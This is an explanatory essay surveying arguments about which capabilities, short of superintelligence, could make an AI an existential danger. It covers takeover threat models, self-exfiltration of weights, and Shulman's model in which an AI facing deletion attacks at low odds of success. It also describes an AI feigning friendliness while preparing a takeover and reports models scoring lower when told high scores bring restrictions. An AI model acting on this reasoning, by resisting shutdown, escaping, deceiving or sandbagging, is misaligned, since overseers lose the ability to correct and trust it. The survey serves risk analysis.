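# Which capabilities would make an AI system an existential danger

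## Existential danger, capability and superintelligence

An AI system is an existential danger if it has the power to cause human extinction or permanently end humanity's control over its own future. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) traces this worry back to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and to the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected intelligent machines to "take control" eventually. The classic argument is about superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans in practically every intellectual field, and many warnings are still based on the assumption that nothing less could threaten humanity's survival. Others argue that a few abilities at the level of the best human experts could be enough, if one system had them together. The abilities usually named are copying itself out of its developer's control, designing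 viruses, persuading people, and doing AI research.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation group Apollo Research, collected published definitions of "loss of control" over AI, which disagree about how capable the AI must be. Some require an AI more intelligent than humans, and some explicitly mention superintelligence. One, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, refers only to a "sufficiently capable machine", without specifying which capabilities it needs or how advanced they must be.

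### Catastrophes with and without recovery

A common starting point is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), under which an existential risk threatens either to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to destroy, permanently and drastically, its potential for a good future. The word "prematurely" matters because, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so extinction as such can't be the catastrophe.

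The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, but it and the two world wars barely show on a graph of world population over the last century, and humanity recovered from all three. An asteroid impact on the scale of the one that wiped out the dinosaurs would be an existential catastrophe, because there might be nobody left to recover. Bostrom drew the same distinction in his first paper on the subject, *Existential Risks* (2002), using the terms "endurable" and "terminal".

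Bostrom uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how much worse human extinction could be than a catastrophe that leaves survivors. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see a larger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth should stay habitable for another billion years or so and only extinction would prevent people from living through that time.

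The distinction matters even if one rejects Parfit's valuation, because the last step may also be much the hardest to bring about. Vold and Harris note that experts consider human extinction from nuclear war fairly unlikely, and that it would more likely result from ruined land and scarce resources than from the explosions. Bostrom similarly argues that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse of civilisation must explain why the survivors would not rebuild. So evidence that an AI system could help kill millions of people is alarming, but it doesn't establish an existential danger unless something would also kill the survivors or keep them from ever recovering.

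Humanity could also survive but permanently lose control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis guided by more than 100 experts, defines loss of control more broadly, as any scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Only the cases where regaining control is impossible are existential. Stix and colleagues distinguish "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage but can be contained, perhaps at great cost, from "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and maximally severe. Their example of the strict kind is human extinction.

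Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life rather than *Homo sapiens*, so a future of flourishing machines without people might not count as a catastrophe under his definition. It does count in the sense used here, which is about humans and their control.

### Models, weights and agents

Most of the systems at issue are built around a language model. Developers make one by training a neural network, a large set of simple connected processing units, on enormous quantities of text until it can do tasks such as answering questions, translating and writing computer code. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between the units, and developers do not write the rules by hand. Further training then refines the model's behaviour.

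Those connection strengths, called the model's weights, are numbers that anyone can copy perfectly. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run as many copies of the model as the hardware allows. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others keep them secret, and the theft or escape of those weights would be serious.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight. It typically consists of a model and software that lets the model use tools to create files, run programs, act on the web, or hand parts of the job to other agents. An agent can act before anyone reads its output, whereas a chatbot that only produces text affects the world mostly through the people who read it.

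### Capability, propensity and access

People who talk about "dangerous AI" often confuse capability, propensity and access. A system's capability is what it can do, and how well, under given conditions. Its propensity is how likely it is to use a capability harmfully. Its access is the resources and permissions it has, such as internet connections, money, accounts and authority to run code. A locksmith, for example, has the capability to open most front doors but almost no propensity to burgle houses, and may lack access on a given evening because they are miles away without any tools.

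Bengio and colleagues consider three conditions necessary for losing control of an AI: the system must be able to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to do so, and its deployment must give it the opportunity. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks, even if both run on the same model. Regulators have started to draw this distinction too. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to examine their models' propensities and affordances (roughly, what a model's surroundings let it do) as well as their capabilities.

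We can ask which capabilities would make an AI system an existential danger separately from what its goals would be, because of what Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis. Vold and Harris state it as the claim that a system's intelligent capacities are logically independent of its goals. For example, knowing how good a system is at biology is not enough by itself to predict what it will do with the knowledge. This is a modest claim, since training shapes abilities and goals together and they may well be correlated in practice.

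A capable AI system poses an actual danger only if it has harmful goals of its own or harmful people direct it. Having harmful goals is one form of misalignment, a tendency to act against the intentions of the system's developers, its users or society. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) proposes, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, *assuming* misuse or misalignment. The rule is deliberately cautious, so a model can count as highly dangerous even if it never hurts anyone.

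Shevlane and colleagues count harm as "extreme" from around tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is a sensible point for a developer to start worrying, but it is several orders of magnitude short of extinction. A finding that a model has crossed such a threshold therefore does not by itself show that the model threatens humanity's survival.

Capability and access are hard to separate in practice. A sufficiently able system might obtain access that nobody meant to give it. Stix and colleagues, for instance, ask developers to allow for future systems that manipulate users into granting them more resources and permissions. New tools can also change what a system can do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a deployment which looked acceptable under restricted access may carry different risks once someone connects it to more powerful tools.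 Shevlane and colleagues observe that a system need not have every relevant ability itself, since users, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply what is missing. It is therefore more useful to ask what a system could do with the access it would plausibly have or get than what it could do in isolation.

A threat model describes the causal steps by which an AI system could lead to a given harm. A good one specifies which abilities each step requires and where people could intervene. A list of worrying capabilities does not explain how they could lead to catastrophe without such a model. Bengio and colleagues name the lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control, so arguments in this area often rest on steps nobody has examined closely.

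### How evaluators measure capability

A capability evaluation is a systematic test of what a model or agent can do. Evaluators give the system tasks, such as answering specialist questions or finding flaws in software, and compare its results with a fixed standard or with human performance. Propensity evaluations, which Shevlane and colleagues call alignment evaluations, test what a model tends to do, such as whether it resists being shut down or pursues goals that nobody gave it.

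Capability evaluations can overstate a model's usefulness, because test questions are usually tidier than real work. They can also understate what the model can do if they leave out the relevant ability, or if they separately test several abilities that matter mainly in combination. The model may also hold back. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. A model's propensities can therefore distort the measurement of its capabilities, which complicates the distinction drawn above.

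### From average human to superintelligence

Capability is a matter of degree and is usually measured against human performance. Average human level is what a typical adult can do, and top human performance is what the best specialists in a field can do. The two levels are close in some activities but hardly comparable in others, such as programming, where the average adult cannot write a working program at all.

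In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) classify AI systems separately by depth and breadth. For anything that counts as AI, depth runs from "emerging" (equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better) through "competent" (at least as good as 50% of skilled adults), "expert" (90%) and "exceptional" (99%) to "superhuman" (better than everyone). Breadth is either narrow, covering a clearly defined set of tasks, or general, covering a wide range of mental tasks including learning new skills. AlphaFold is superhuman but narrow, because it outperforms every human at predicting the shapes of proteins but can't do unrelated tasks such as holding a conversation.

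General human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is a system with human-level ability across most mental tasks. Definitions differ on which humans to compare it with, so people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may mean different things by the term. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, uses the median human and equates this with the "competent" level of Morris and colleagues. But the two standards differ slightly, because Morris and colleagues compare a system only with people who already have the relevant skill, and the median programmer writes far better code than the median person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult. In an interview reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the mental tasks that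 most people typically do, from "full AGI", which covers the whole human range, including exceptional feats like devising new scientific theories.

Superintelligence lies beyond all of these. Genewein and colleagues set a particularly high bar for it, requiring a system to reliably outperform, in virtually every field, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They add that a system performing only at expert level, but across a broad set of tasks, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. This seems reasonable because, as Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* notes, no single person has top expert ability in everything, and only a large collection of experts comes close.

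None of this sets a single threshold for being "smarter than humans". A hypothetical system might write software as well as the best engineers and reason about biology as well as the leading specialists, yet negotiate only about as well as an average adult and be unable to fold a shirt reliably with a robot arm. Such a system is plainly not a superintelligence. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their requirements for AGI, so its clumsiness would not count against it on their grid, but it would still need to do well on most other mental tasks to qualify as general.

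A system's average ability across fields doesn't show how dangerous it is. A system at the 98th percentile of human performance in two fields and the 38th in eight others has an average of 50, the same as a system at the 50th percentile in all ten, but the two could pose very different threats. The threat from the first depends on whether its two strong fields are ones that a threat model requires, and whether people or other machines could make up for its weaknesses. Morris and colleagues add that the order in which a system gains its strengths may matter for safety, because gaining strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning could be dangerous.

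Real systems are uneven in this way, and researchers usually call their profiles "jagged". As of December 2026, the strongest public models match or exceed human specialists at many tasks in mathematics, programming and science, but they are still not general enough to meet the stricter definitions of AGI. Genewein and colleagues report that frontier models have translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and have found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system.

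## The argument that a few capabilities would be enough

The classic argument about superintelligence assumes a machine that is strong at everything, which leaves out systems that are strong at some tasks and weak at others. Its first step is that an AI could become superintelligent, and its second is that a superintelligence could take over the world. The best-known version is Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Writers who think a few capabilities would be enough mostly accept the second step, but ask how much of it depends on the machine being superintelligent.

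An argument map hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, breaks the book's case into premises. One is that a superintelligence would have "the cognitive and physical means" to bring everything on Earth, including people, under its control. This premise is about why an AI would win if it turned against people. The other premises, about why it would turn against them, are that intelligence does not determine a system's goals and that most goals give it some reason to acquire power. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the arguments about goals as the "Problem of Power-Seeking".

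### Bostrom's six superpowers

*Superintelligence 8*, a guide to the book for an online reading group, summarises six "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom thought might matter most to an AI trying to take control:

- intelligence amplification, to make itself more intelligent
- strategising, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition
- social manipulation, to win support and escape human control
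- hacking, to take over computers, money and infrastructure
- technology research, to build things like weapons and surveillance systems
- economic productivity, to earn the money for a takeover

Each label covers several skills. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) mentions forecasting alongside strategic planning, for example, and psychological modelling alongside manipulation.

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of global civilisation. A system that hacked somewhat better than the best human hacker would not have a superpower.

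But the AI need not start with all six, because some skills can produce others. An AI that was very good at AI research might build its own social skills, for instance. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers build a system that increasingly helps to improve itself, until it does most of that work and perhaps gains the superpowers it still lacks. It then prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, and finally acts in the open.

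This means a small set of capabilities could be enough either because they could do the damage themselves or because they could let the system acquire all the others first. In January 2026, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory's *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* announced a website that tracks AI progress towards several takeover scenarios. One scenario, takeover through self-improvement, requires only one dangerous capability, AI development. But the system in that scenario goes on to gain abilities beyond human control, so it may well be superintelligent by the time it threatens anyone. This is the classic argument about superintelligence with a more modest starting point. The more surprising claim is that a system could do the damage while still ordinary or worse at most things.

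Bostrom comes close to that claim in one place. He thinks a "wise singleton" would not need much ability to take over much of the accessible universe. A singleton is an agent with no internal conflicts and no opponents, and a wise one is patient and careful about existential risks. Humanity's own intelligence would be enough, and so would some sets of skills that were strong in only a few narrow areas. However, an AI system in today's world would have about eight billion potential opponents, so we can infer little from this about whether it could win.

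*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) criticises Bostrom for using "intelligence" vaguely, sometimes to mean ability in virtually all domains and sometimes to mean the six superpowers. The paper concludes that the prospects for an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of self-improvement, depend on how hard it is to get better at the specific tasks involved. The same seems true of takeover. If only certain tasks matter, it is more useful to look at those tasks than at intelligence in general.

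### Sotala's crucial capabilities

Kaj Sotala, then at the Foundational Research Institute, took this further in 2018 in a book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, and in a blog post about it, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*. He points out that people worry about superintelligence because it is assumed to have whatever mental abilities a takeover requires. A system with only those abilities would be worrying for the same reason, even though it wouldn't count as superintelligent. Sotala calls these abilities crucial capabilities and warns that people who focus too much on superintelligence might miss a "dumb" AGI that had them. He concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, but says he has no comprehensive list.

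The core of this reply is almost a matter of logic. If superintelligence is dangerous only because it includes certain abilities, then those abilities are dangerous without the rest. But there may not be only a few of them, because a takeover might need so many different abilities that any system with all of them would effectively be a superintelligence.

Sotala also questions how much power the AI needs. Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. Sotala considers this too strict, since an AI that destroyed both humanity and itself in one attack would cause a catastrophe without dominating anything. He therefore adds a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning one that could do serious damage worldwide and kill ten million people or more.

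An AI with a decisive advantage would be an existential danger because it could dominate the world and end human control for good. A major advantage might fall far short of that. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed more than ten million people, and humanity recovered. Sotala suggests that a smaller catastrophe could still contribute to an existential one by causing "global turbulence", in which institutions struggle and long-term planning becomes harder, so that the next out-of-control AI does even more damage. This is possible, but it would require at least one further disaster.

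Sotala says that how capable an AI must be to be dangerous depends on the world as well as on the AI. A given level of ability in biological warfare might pose a major risk if the world's biological defences are weak, but a much smaller one if they are strong. It is therefore hard to set a fixed danger level for any capability, because the level changes whenever defences improve or decay.

Sotala thinks catastrophic damage probably wouldn't require superhuman ability. His chapter (published in Polish in 2024 as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*) gives examples of what people have done without it. The United States and Russia probably have enough nuclear weapons to kill most of humanity, and the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme. In 2017 the WannaCry software infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries and disrupted health care. Sotala thinks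 we have avoided the worst outcomes because of the values of people in key positions, not because mass destruction is beyond human ability.

These examples make it quite plausible that a system at top human level could get a major strategic advantage if it had the right resources, but they don't show that it could get a decisive one. The people who built the nuclear and biological arsenals had states behind them, with money, laboratories, staff and legal authority, so the examples reflect access to resources as much as capability. Sotala notes that no cyberattack on record at the time had directly killed anyone.

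An AI might also act before it was strong enough to expect success. Sotala explains this with a simple model from the researcher Carl Shulman, in which a rational AI turns to aggression if

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation)

Here P is the AI's own estimate of the probability that aggression would succeed, and U is the expected value of each outcome according to the AI's goals. Suppose success is worth 100 to it and failure is worth 0. If continued cooperation is worth 60, the AI will attack only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60%. If it expects its developers to delete it soon, so that cooperation is worth only 5, it will attack at any chance above 5%. Rivals can also lower the threshold, since an AI that waits may lose its opportunity to another AI that moves first.

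So an AI could have reason to attempt a takeover when it is much less capable than it would need to be to succeed. The model assumes that the AI chooses rationally, which Sotala doesn't take for granted, and it doesn't cover the effects of a failed attempt. A failed attempt by a weak system could still kill a lot of people, though it might also serve as a warning.

### Advanced capability and uncontrollable AI

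Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, looks for a description of the systems worth worrying about that doesn't depend on superintelligence, and settles on three properties:

- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world on whoever does them very well. His examples include scientific research, engineering, strategy, hacking and persuasion.
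- *Agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: that model is good enough to represent what would happen if the system gained or kept power over people.

As a rough test, a system has strategic awareness if it can predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. It must also use that understanding when it plans. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, plans its moves but fails this test because it models only the game.

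Carlsmith says that advanced capability doesn't require human-level AI, AGI or superintelligence, but he isn't claiming that a few advanced capabilities are enough for catastrophe. He deliberately set the bar low, so his definition includes some systems that might not be very threatening even collectively. He also doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and notes that the tasks that confer power can change with technology and society. A later step in his argument addresses whether these systems would disempower humanity. In 2021 he put the probability of the whole chain of events by 2070 at about 5%, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

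The German writer Karl von Wendt took up the idea of strategic awareness in 2022 and recommended the term "uncontrollable AI" in place of AGI or superintelligence. He objected that the older terms measure AI against the human mind, which encourages people to assume that there can be no existential risk until machines surpass it. He calls an AI uncontrollable if it can get around nearly all human attempts to correct its decisions or limit its influence.

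Von Wendt describes the conflict as a "game of dominance". The AI is trying to bring about some state of the world, and people who don't want that state try to change its decisions or switch it off. The AI wins if it gets its way regardless. To do that, it only has to be good enough at the right things to beat the opponents it faces, not better than people at everything. He expects manipulating people to be very useful in this game, and moving around in physical space to matter less. The AI also needs strategic awareness, because it has to recognise that it is part of its own plan and that the plan may fail if somebody turns it off. This requires no consciousness or sense of self.

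The game is a helpful way to think about the problem, but it doesn't show which capabilities an AI would need to win. An uncontrollable AI is defined as one that beats human attempts at control, so calling a system uncontrollable assumes the outcome we wanted to predict. Von Wendt admits that the necessary conditions are unclear and calls this an important area for research. He mostly argues that there is no good reason to think superintelligence is necessary, which is a weaker claim than that a less capable AI would be enough.

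He also compares the AI to a company that resists environmental regulation by lobbying or by moving its factories abroad. The comparison partly weakens his argument, because although companies often win such contests, governments can try again. Humanity loses its future only if one defeat rules out further attempts.

### Five premises

None of these authors defends the complete argument that a few capabilities at the level of the best human experts would be enough. It needs five premises:

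1. Some limited set of capabilities is enough to make an AI system an existential danger.
2. Top human performance in those capabilities is enough.
3. One system could have all of them together.
4. They tend to arrive together as AI models improve.
5. Existing defences would not stop a system that had them.

If premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 are true, an AI system could be an existential danger without being superintelligent. Premise 4 is about how likely this is and how much warning we would get. If the capabilities arrived years apart, people would have time to study each one and prepare. If they arrived together, a developer who was only trying to make a better general-purpose model might produce the whole set.

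Sotala and von Wendt both hold premise 1, although neither says exactly which capabilities are in the set. Bostrom holds a version of it, that a few skills might be enough for a system to acquire the rest. Carlsmith says only that being able to do some set of power-granting tasks makes a system worth taking seriously.

Premise 2 has much less support. Bostrom's superpowers have to exceed the abilities of the rest of civilisation combined, and Carlsmith's systems have to outperform the best humans, though he doesn't say by how much. Von Wendt doesn't specify a level. Sotala comes closest to endorsing the premise, but his examples are about catastrophic damage, and he presents crucial capabilities mainly as a route to a *major* strategic advantage. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, has argued that human-level systems could defeat humanity, but his case relies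 on an enormous number of copies. So anyone who thinks that a single system at top human level would be an existential danger needs a further argument.

Most of them take premise 3 for granted. Carlsmith doesn't need it, because he lets many smaller systems count together as one and adds up the effects of all power-seeking systems. Sotala relaxes it by suggesting that an AI could use one crucial capability to make up for the lack of others, for example by persuading people with the missing skills to help. None of the four argues for premise 4, which depends on how abilities vary across real models.

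Premise 5 is true by definition for von Wendt's uncontrollable AI, and Bostrom thinks it is true of a superintelligence. Sotala treats it as a condition, saying that an AI could be a catastrophic risk if its offensive abilities in some crucial field can beat existing defences. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* argues that an AI can break the entire defence by winning in any one domain sufficient for takeover. This assumes that winning in one domain could be enough, which is the point in dispute.

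It makes sense to judge premise 1 with roughly expert-level abilities in mind, because premise 2 limits the system to the level of the best human experts. Premise 1 is easy to accept if the system can be arbitrarily good at its few skills. For instance, a machine that could talk anyone into anything would hardly need to know any biology. A system limited to expert level would probably need more skills, many copies of itself, or a lot of help.

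### Does power come from a few abilities?

Bostrom begins his discussion of superpowers by claiming that humans dominate the planet because they have a slightly larger set of mental abilities than other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, that brains had already grown far more in size and complexity before humans appeared, without any comparable gain in power. Bostrom supposes that a supercomputer would be to us as we are to mice, but Davis suggests it might be more like an elephant to a mouse. Carlsmith similarly notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

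One participant in the reading group suggested that humans might have become different because they were better at storing and passing on knowledge, and asked why anyone should credit general intelligence instead. Another argued that changes in human intelligence can't explain the enormous growth in human abilities over the last 20,000 years, so most of that growth must have come from accumulated culture and technology.

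If this is right, it partly supports premise 1, because it suggests that power can depend more on a few specific abilities than on overall intelligence. But the ability in question isn't one of the usual candidates, and it took a very large number of people many thousands of years to turn it into dominance. An AI system might need much less time because it could start from the knowledge humanity has already written down, but it would still need some way to use this knowledge in the physical world.

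The set may also have to include the ability to survive without humans. Sotala observes that an AI which relies on the human economy for resources such as electricity would endanger itself by destroying that economy. Even if it could carry out an attack, doing so might make sense only if it could rebuild the infrastructure afterwards. A few abilities at the level of human experts may not be enough, since keeping power stations and chip factories running takes many people with different skills. The AI would have less to do itself if people had already automated some of this work.

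An AI that did not care about its own survival would not have to meet this requirement. But if it were destroyed along with its victims, it could not deal with any survivors, so the attack would have to kill everyone. Which capabilities would be enough therefore depends on the AI's goal. Causing human extinction requires different abilities from ruling living humans permanently, and arguments about "takeover" alone tend not to distinguish the two.

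### The objection from general judgement

A system with a few exceptional skills might not be able to use them to take over. Bostrom himself allowed for what *AI as IA* (2025) describes as "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly surpass humans in one field but have no use outside it. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes better than any biologist, but nobody thinks it could plan a takeover. A takeover would involve choosing between courses of action, noticing when something had gone wrong, and responding to opponents who adapt. If this requires a broad understanding of the world, a system that could combine a few skills to take over would have to be fairly general.

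One participant in the reading group worried about an AI that could only trade shares but did it so well that it gained a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would shut the stock markets before it tolerated this, and that people who wanted to buy shares would have to turn up in person and sign on paper. The trading system depends entirely on rules that people can change, and it has no way to respond if they do. One commenter was more worried about an AI that ran a shipping company, because it would know how to deal with the physical world.

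The objection succeeds against the most literal reading of premise 1, that a few expert skills would be enough on their own. Carlsmith in effect accepts the objection, since he lists planning and strategic awareness as separate requirements. In a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he says an AI must be able to search for plans, choose between them and carry them out for a takeover attempt to succeed. Sotala writes that crucial capabilities could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence, but his chapter is mostly about systems with general intelligence, including the one he calls a "dumb" AGI.

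The judgement may not have to be exceptional. Carlsmith's standard for strategic awareness is roughly human level, and a system might get by with unremarkable judgement if it were outstanding at a few other things, as some people do. General-purpose language models fit this description much better than AlphaFold does, because they are broadly competent and excel in some areas. Premise 1 is more defensible if we take it to mean a few capabilities at a very high level on top of broad competence, including competent planning. Such a system would still be far short of superintelligence, but it would need more capabilities than the usual list of four suggests.

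### The objection that intelligence has no single dimension

Some critics dismiss worries about superintelligence by arguing that intelligence is not one quantity, so it makes no sense to say that a machine has more of it than we do. Sotala replies that an AI doesn't need to be superintelligent in every dimension, only in the ones we care about. Carlsmith agrees that intelligence has many dimensions but points out that we can often make comparisons anyway, just as we can say a mansion is better than a shack even though the quality of a house has many dimensions.

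Sotala's answer works. If anything, the critics' view makes it easier to imagine a system that is excellent at dangerous tasks and poor at everything else. But the same view weakens premise 4. If the abilities are separate, there is no obvious reason why progress in one should lead to progress in the others, and developers might be able to build systems that are useful in many ways but weak at dangerous tasks. So someone who uses Sotala's answer to defend premise 1 needs independent evidence for premise 4.

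### When people supply the planning

The missing judgement could also come from people. An intelligence agency could have an AI that is superb at hacking, persuasion and analysis but never forms plans of its own. The agency could choose the targets, decide when to act and when to hide, and leave the execution to the AI. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, was a simple case of this, since the people behind it did the planning. In this variant of the argument, the people and the AI together must have the planning and strategic awareness that Carlsmith describes, but the AI itself need not.

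If people direct the AI, the danger could arrive sooner, because humans already know how to plan. It could also be easier to detect. Those people have to communicate, move money and perhaps break laws, and police and foreign governments know how to look for such activity. People can also direct only a limited number of systems at once, a limit that doesn't apply to autonomous systems.

Skill and planning may not be enough. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares a person's resources to the rungs of a ladder. AI can add missing rungs, such as information, code or plans, but the other rungs matter just as much. A model might write propaganda for someone with no audience that trusts them, or explain uranium enrichment to someone with no centrifuges. The same model can therefore pose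 very different risks depending on who uses it, and a state that already has most of the rungs is a much more serious worry than a lone amateur.

People might even lend an AI their power without meaning any harm. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google follows an AI adviser's recommendations, which make the company steadily more powerful until nobody can stop it. The adviser remains officially confined the whole time, and the company provides the money, staff and legal standing the AI lacks.

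An AI directed by people seems more likely to lead to a loss of control than to extinction, because very few people want everyone dead, but many have wanted to rule. If a small group used AI to seize power over everyone else, most of humanity would lose its say over the future. Whether that counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how long it would last, and human rulers grow old, quarrel and die. To make their rule permanent, they would need reliable successors or an AI that could keep the regime going without them. Such an AI would need the judgement that this version of the argument leaves to people.

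## Which capabilities have been put on the list

Premise 1 claims that a limited set of capabilities is enough to make an AI system an existential danger, so someone has to specify which capabilities are in the set. Several people have published lists since 2023, and the lists overlap a good deal. But most were meant to tell AI developers what to test for, rather than to describe a set that would be enough for a catastrophe.

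### The main lists

The longest list comes from Shevlane and colleagues, who name nine dangerous capabilities:

- *cyber-offence*: finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems, and avoiding detection while doing so
- *deception*: making people believe false things, and keeping track of what to hide from them
- *persuasion and manipulation*: changing what people believe, or getting them to do things they otherwise wouldn't
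- *political strategy*: gaining and using influence in situations with many competing parties
- *weapons acquisition*: getting hold of existing weapons or helping to make new ones
- *long-horizon planning*: making plans with many steps and adapting them when something goes wrong
- *AI development*: building new AI systems, or making existing ones better at dangerous tasks
- *situational awareness*: knowing that it is an AI model, and whether people are testing it or really using it
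- *self-proliferation*: getting out of its developer's systems, earning money and running copies elsewhere

Two of the four usual candidates are only parts of entries here. Virus design falls under weapons acquisition, and self-exfiltration falls under self-proliferation. Shevlane and colleagues deliberately omit generally useful abilities, such as understanding text and browsing the internet, even though these could matter too. The nine capabilities are therefore in addition to broad competence, as they are in the more defensible version of premise 1. Shevlane and colleagues predict that the riskiest scenarios will combine several of the nine, but leave the question of which combinations are most dangerous to further research.

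Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, listed seven capabilities in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*, a September 2023 post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. His list resembles the list of nine but omits political strategy and deception. His main point is that if the worry is misalignment, the most important capability is one outside the seven, a model's ability to copy its own weights to a server its owner doesn't control. A developer who notices that a model is doing harm can limit the damage by shutting it down or deleting it, but only while the model runs on the developer's own servers. An escape is probably irreversible, because copies are easy to make and hard to find.

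Leike then sorts the other capabilities by whether they help a model escape. Persuasion and hacking do, while weapon design, AI research and systematic deception mostly don't, though they affect how much harm the model could do afterwards. Autonomous replication matters only once the model has escaped, and he expects it to be easier than escaping because far more people could do it than could steal the weights.

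He didn't claim that escape would be enough to cause a catastrophe. He thought an escaped model would most likely fail to keep up with newer models, and might do no more than pay its computing bills through crime. That would cause a lot of harm, but far less than human extinction.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes six "tripwires", capabilities that should oblige a developer to have stronger safeguards in place, and to delay its work if it doesn't. They are the ability to:

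- advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon
- help a moderately resourced state develop much more damaging weapons of this kind
- make professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
- raise such a state's hacking operations to the level of the top intelligence services
- find or exploit valuable software flaws dramatically faster
- automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it

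To get onto this list, a capability must fit a plausible threat model, call for safeguards that are hard to put in place, and perhaps arrive fairly soon. It must also be possible to describe a demanding test for it. The potential damage must be high even after society has responded, which rules out some familiar worries. For example, AI could make fraud much easier, but banks would probably notice the early cases and improve their defences before the losses became enormous.

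"High" here means a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real likelihood of more than $100 billion. Karnofsky notes that COVID-19 cost trillions, so a capability can belong on his list without being an existential danger.

His method is relevant to premise 2, the claim that top human performance is enough. He mostly considers abilities that at least some people have, and asks what could go wrong if an AI with a human expert's abilities could be copied, run at scale and offered to many users. Much of the danger then comes from the number of copies and users rather than each copy's skill.

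| Capability | Shevlane and colleagues | Leike | Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape and replication | Yes | Yes, escape singled out | No |
| Biological and other weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, two tripwires |
| Persuasion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes, two tripwires |
| Long-term planning | Yes | Yes | Possible addition |
| Situational awareness | Yes | Yes | No |
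| Deception | Yes | Only as adding to harm after escape | Possible addition, as evading oversight |
| Political strategy | Yes | No | No |

### TakeOverBench's four scenarios

None of these lists specifies which capabilities would have to occur together. The clearest public attempt to do so is TakeOverBench, a website that PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory launched in January 2026. It matches the nine capabilities from Shevlane and colleagues to public benchmarks (standard tests with published scores) and presents four original takeover scenarios, each with a list of the capabilities it requires.

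In one scenario, an AI takes over using weapons of mass destruction, which requires seven capabilities, including situational awareness, long-horizon planning, cyber-offence and self-proliferation. Takeover through persuasion and manipulation requires six, including the same four. Takeover by several colluding AIs that already hold powerful positions requires only planning, situational awareness and political strategy. Takeover through self-improvement requires only the ability to develop AI.

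A scenario that requires fewer capabilities is not necessarily easier for an AI to carry out. Self-improvement has the shortest list, but the AI might have to be extraordinarily good at AI development. The collusion scenario also has a short list, because it assumes that people have already put AIs in powerful positions and given them the access that an AI in the weapons scenario would have to get for itself.

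Situational awareness and long-horizon planning appear in three of the four scenarios, but neither is among the four capabilities usually listed. If the scenarios' makers are right about which capabilities each scenario requires, the usual list omits the ones required most often.

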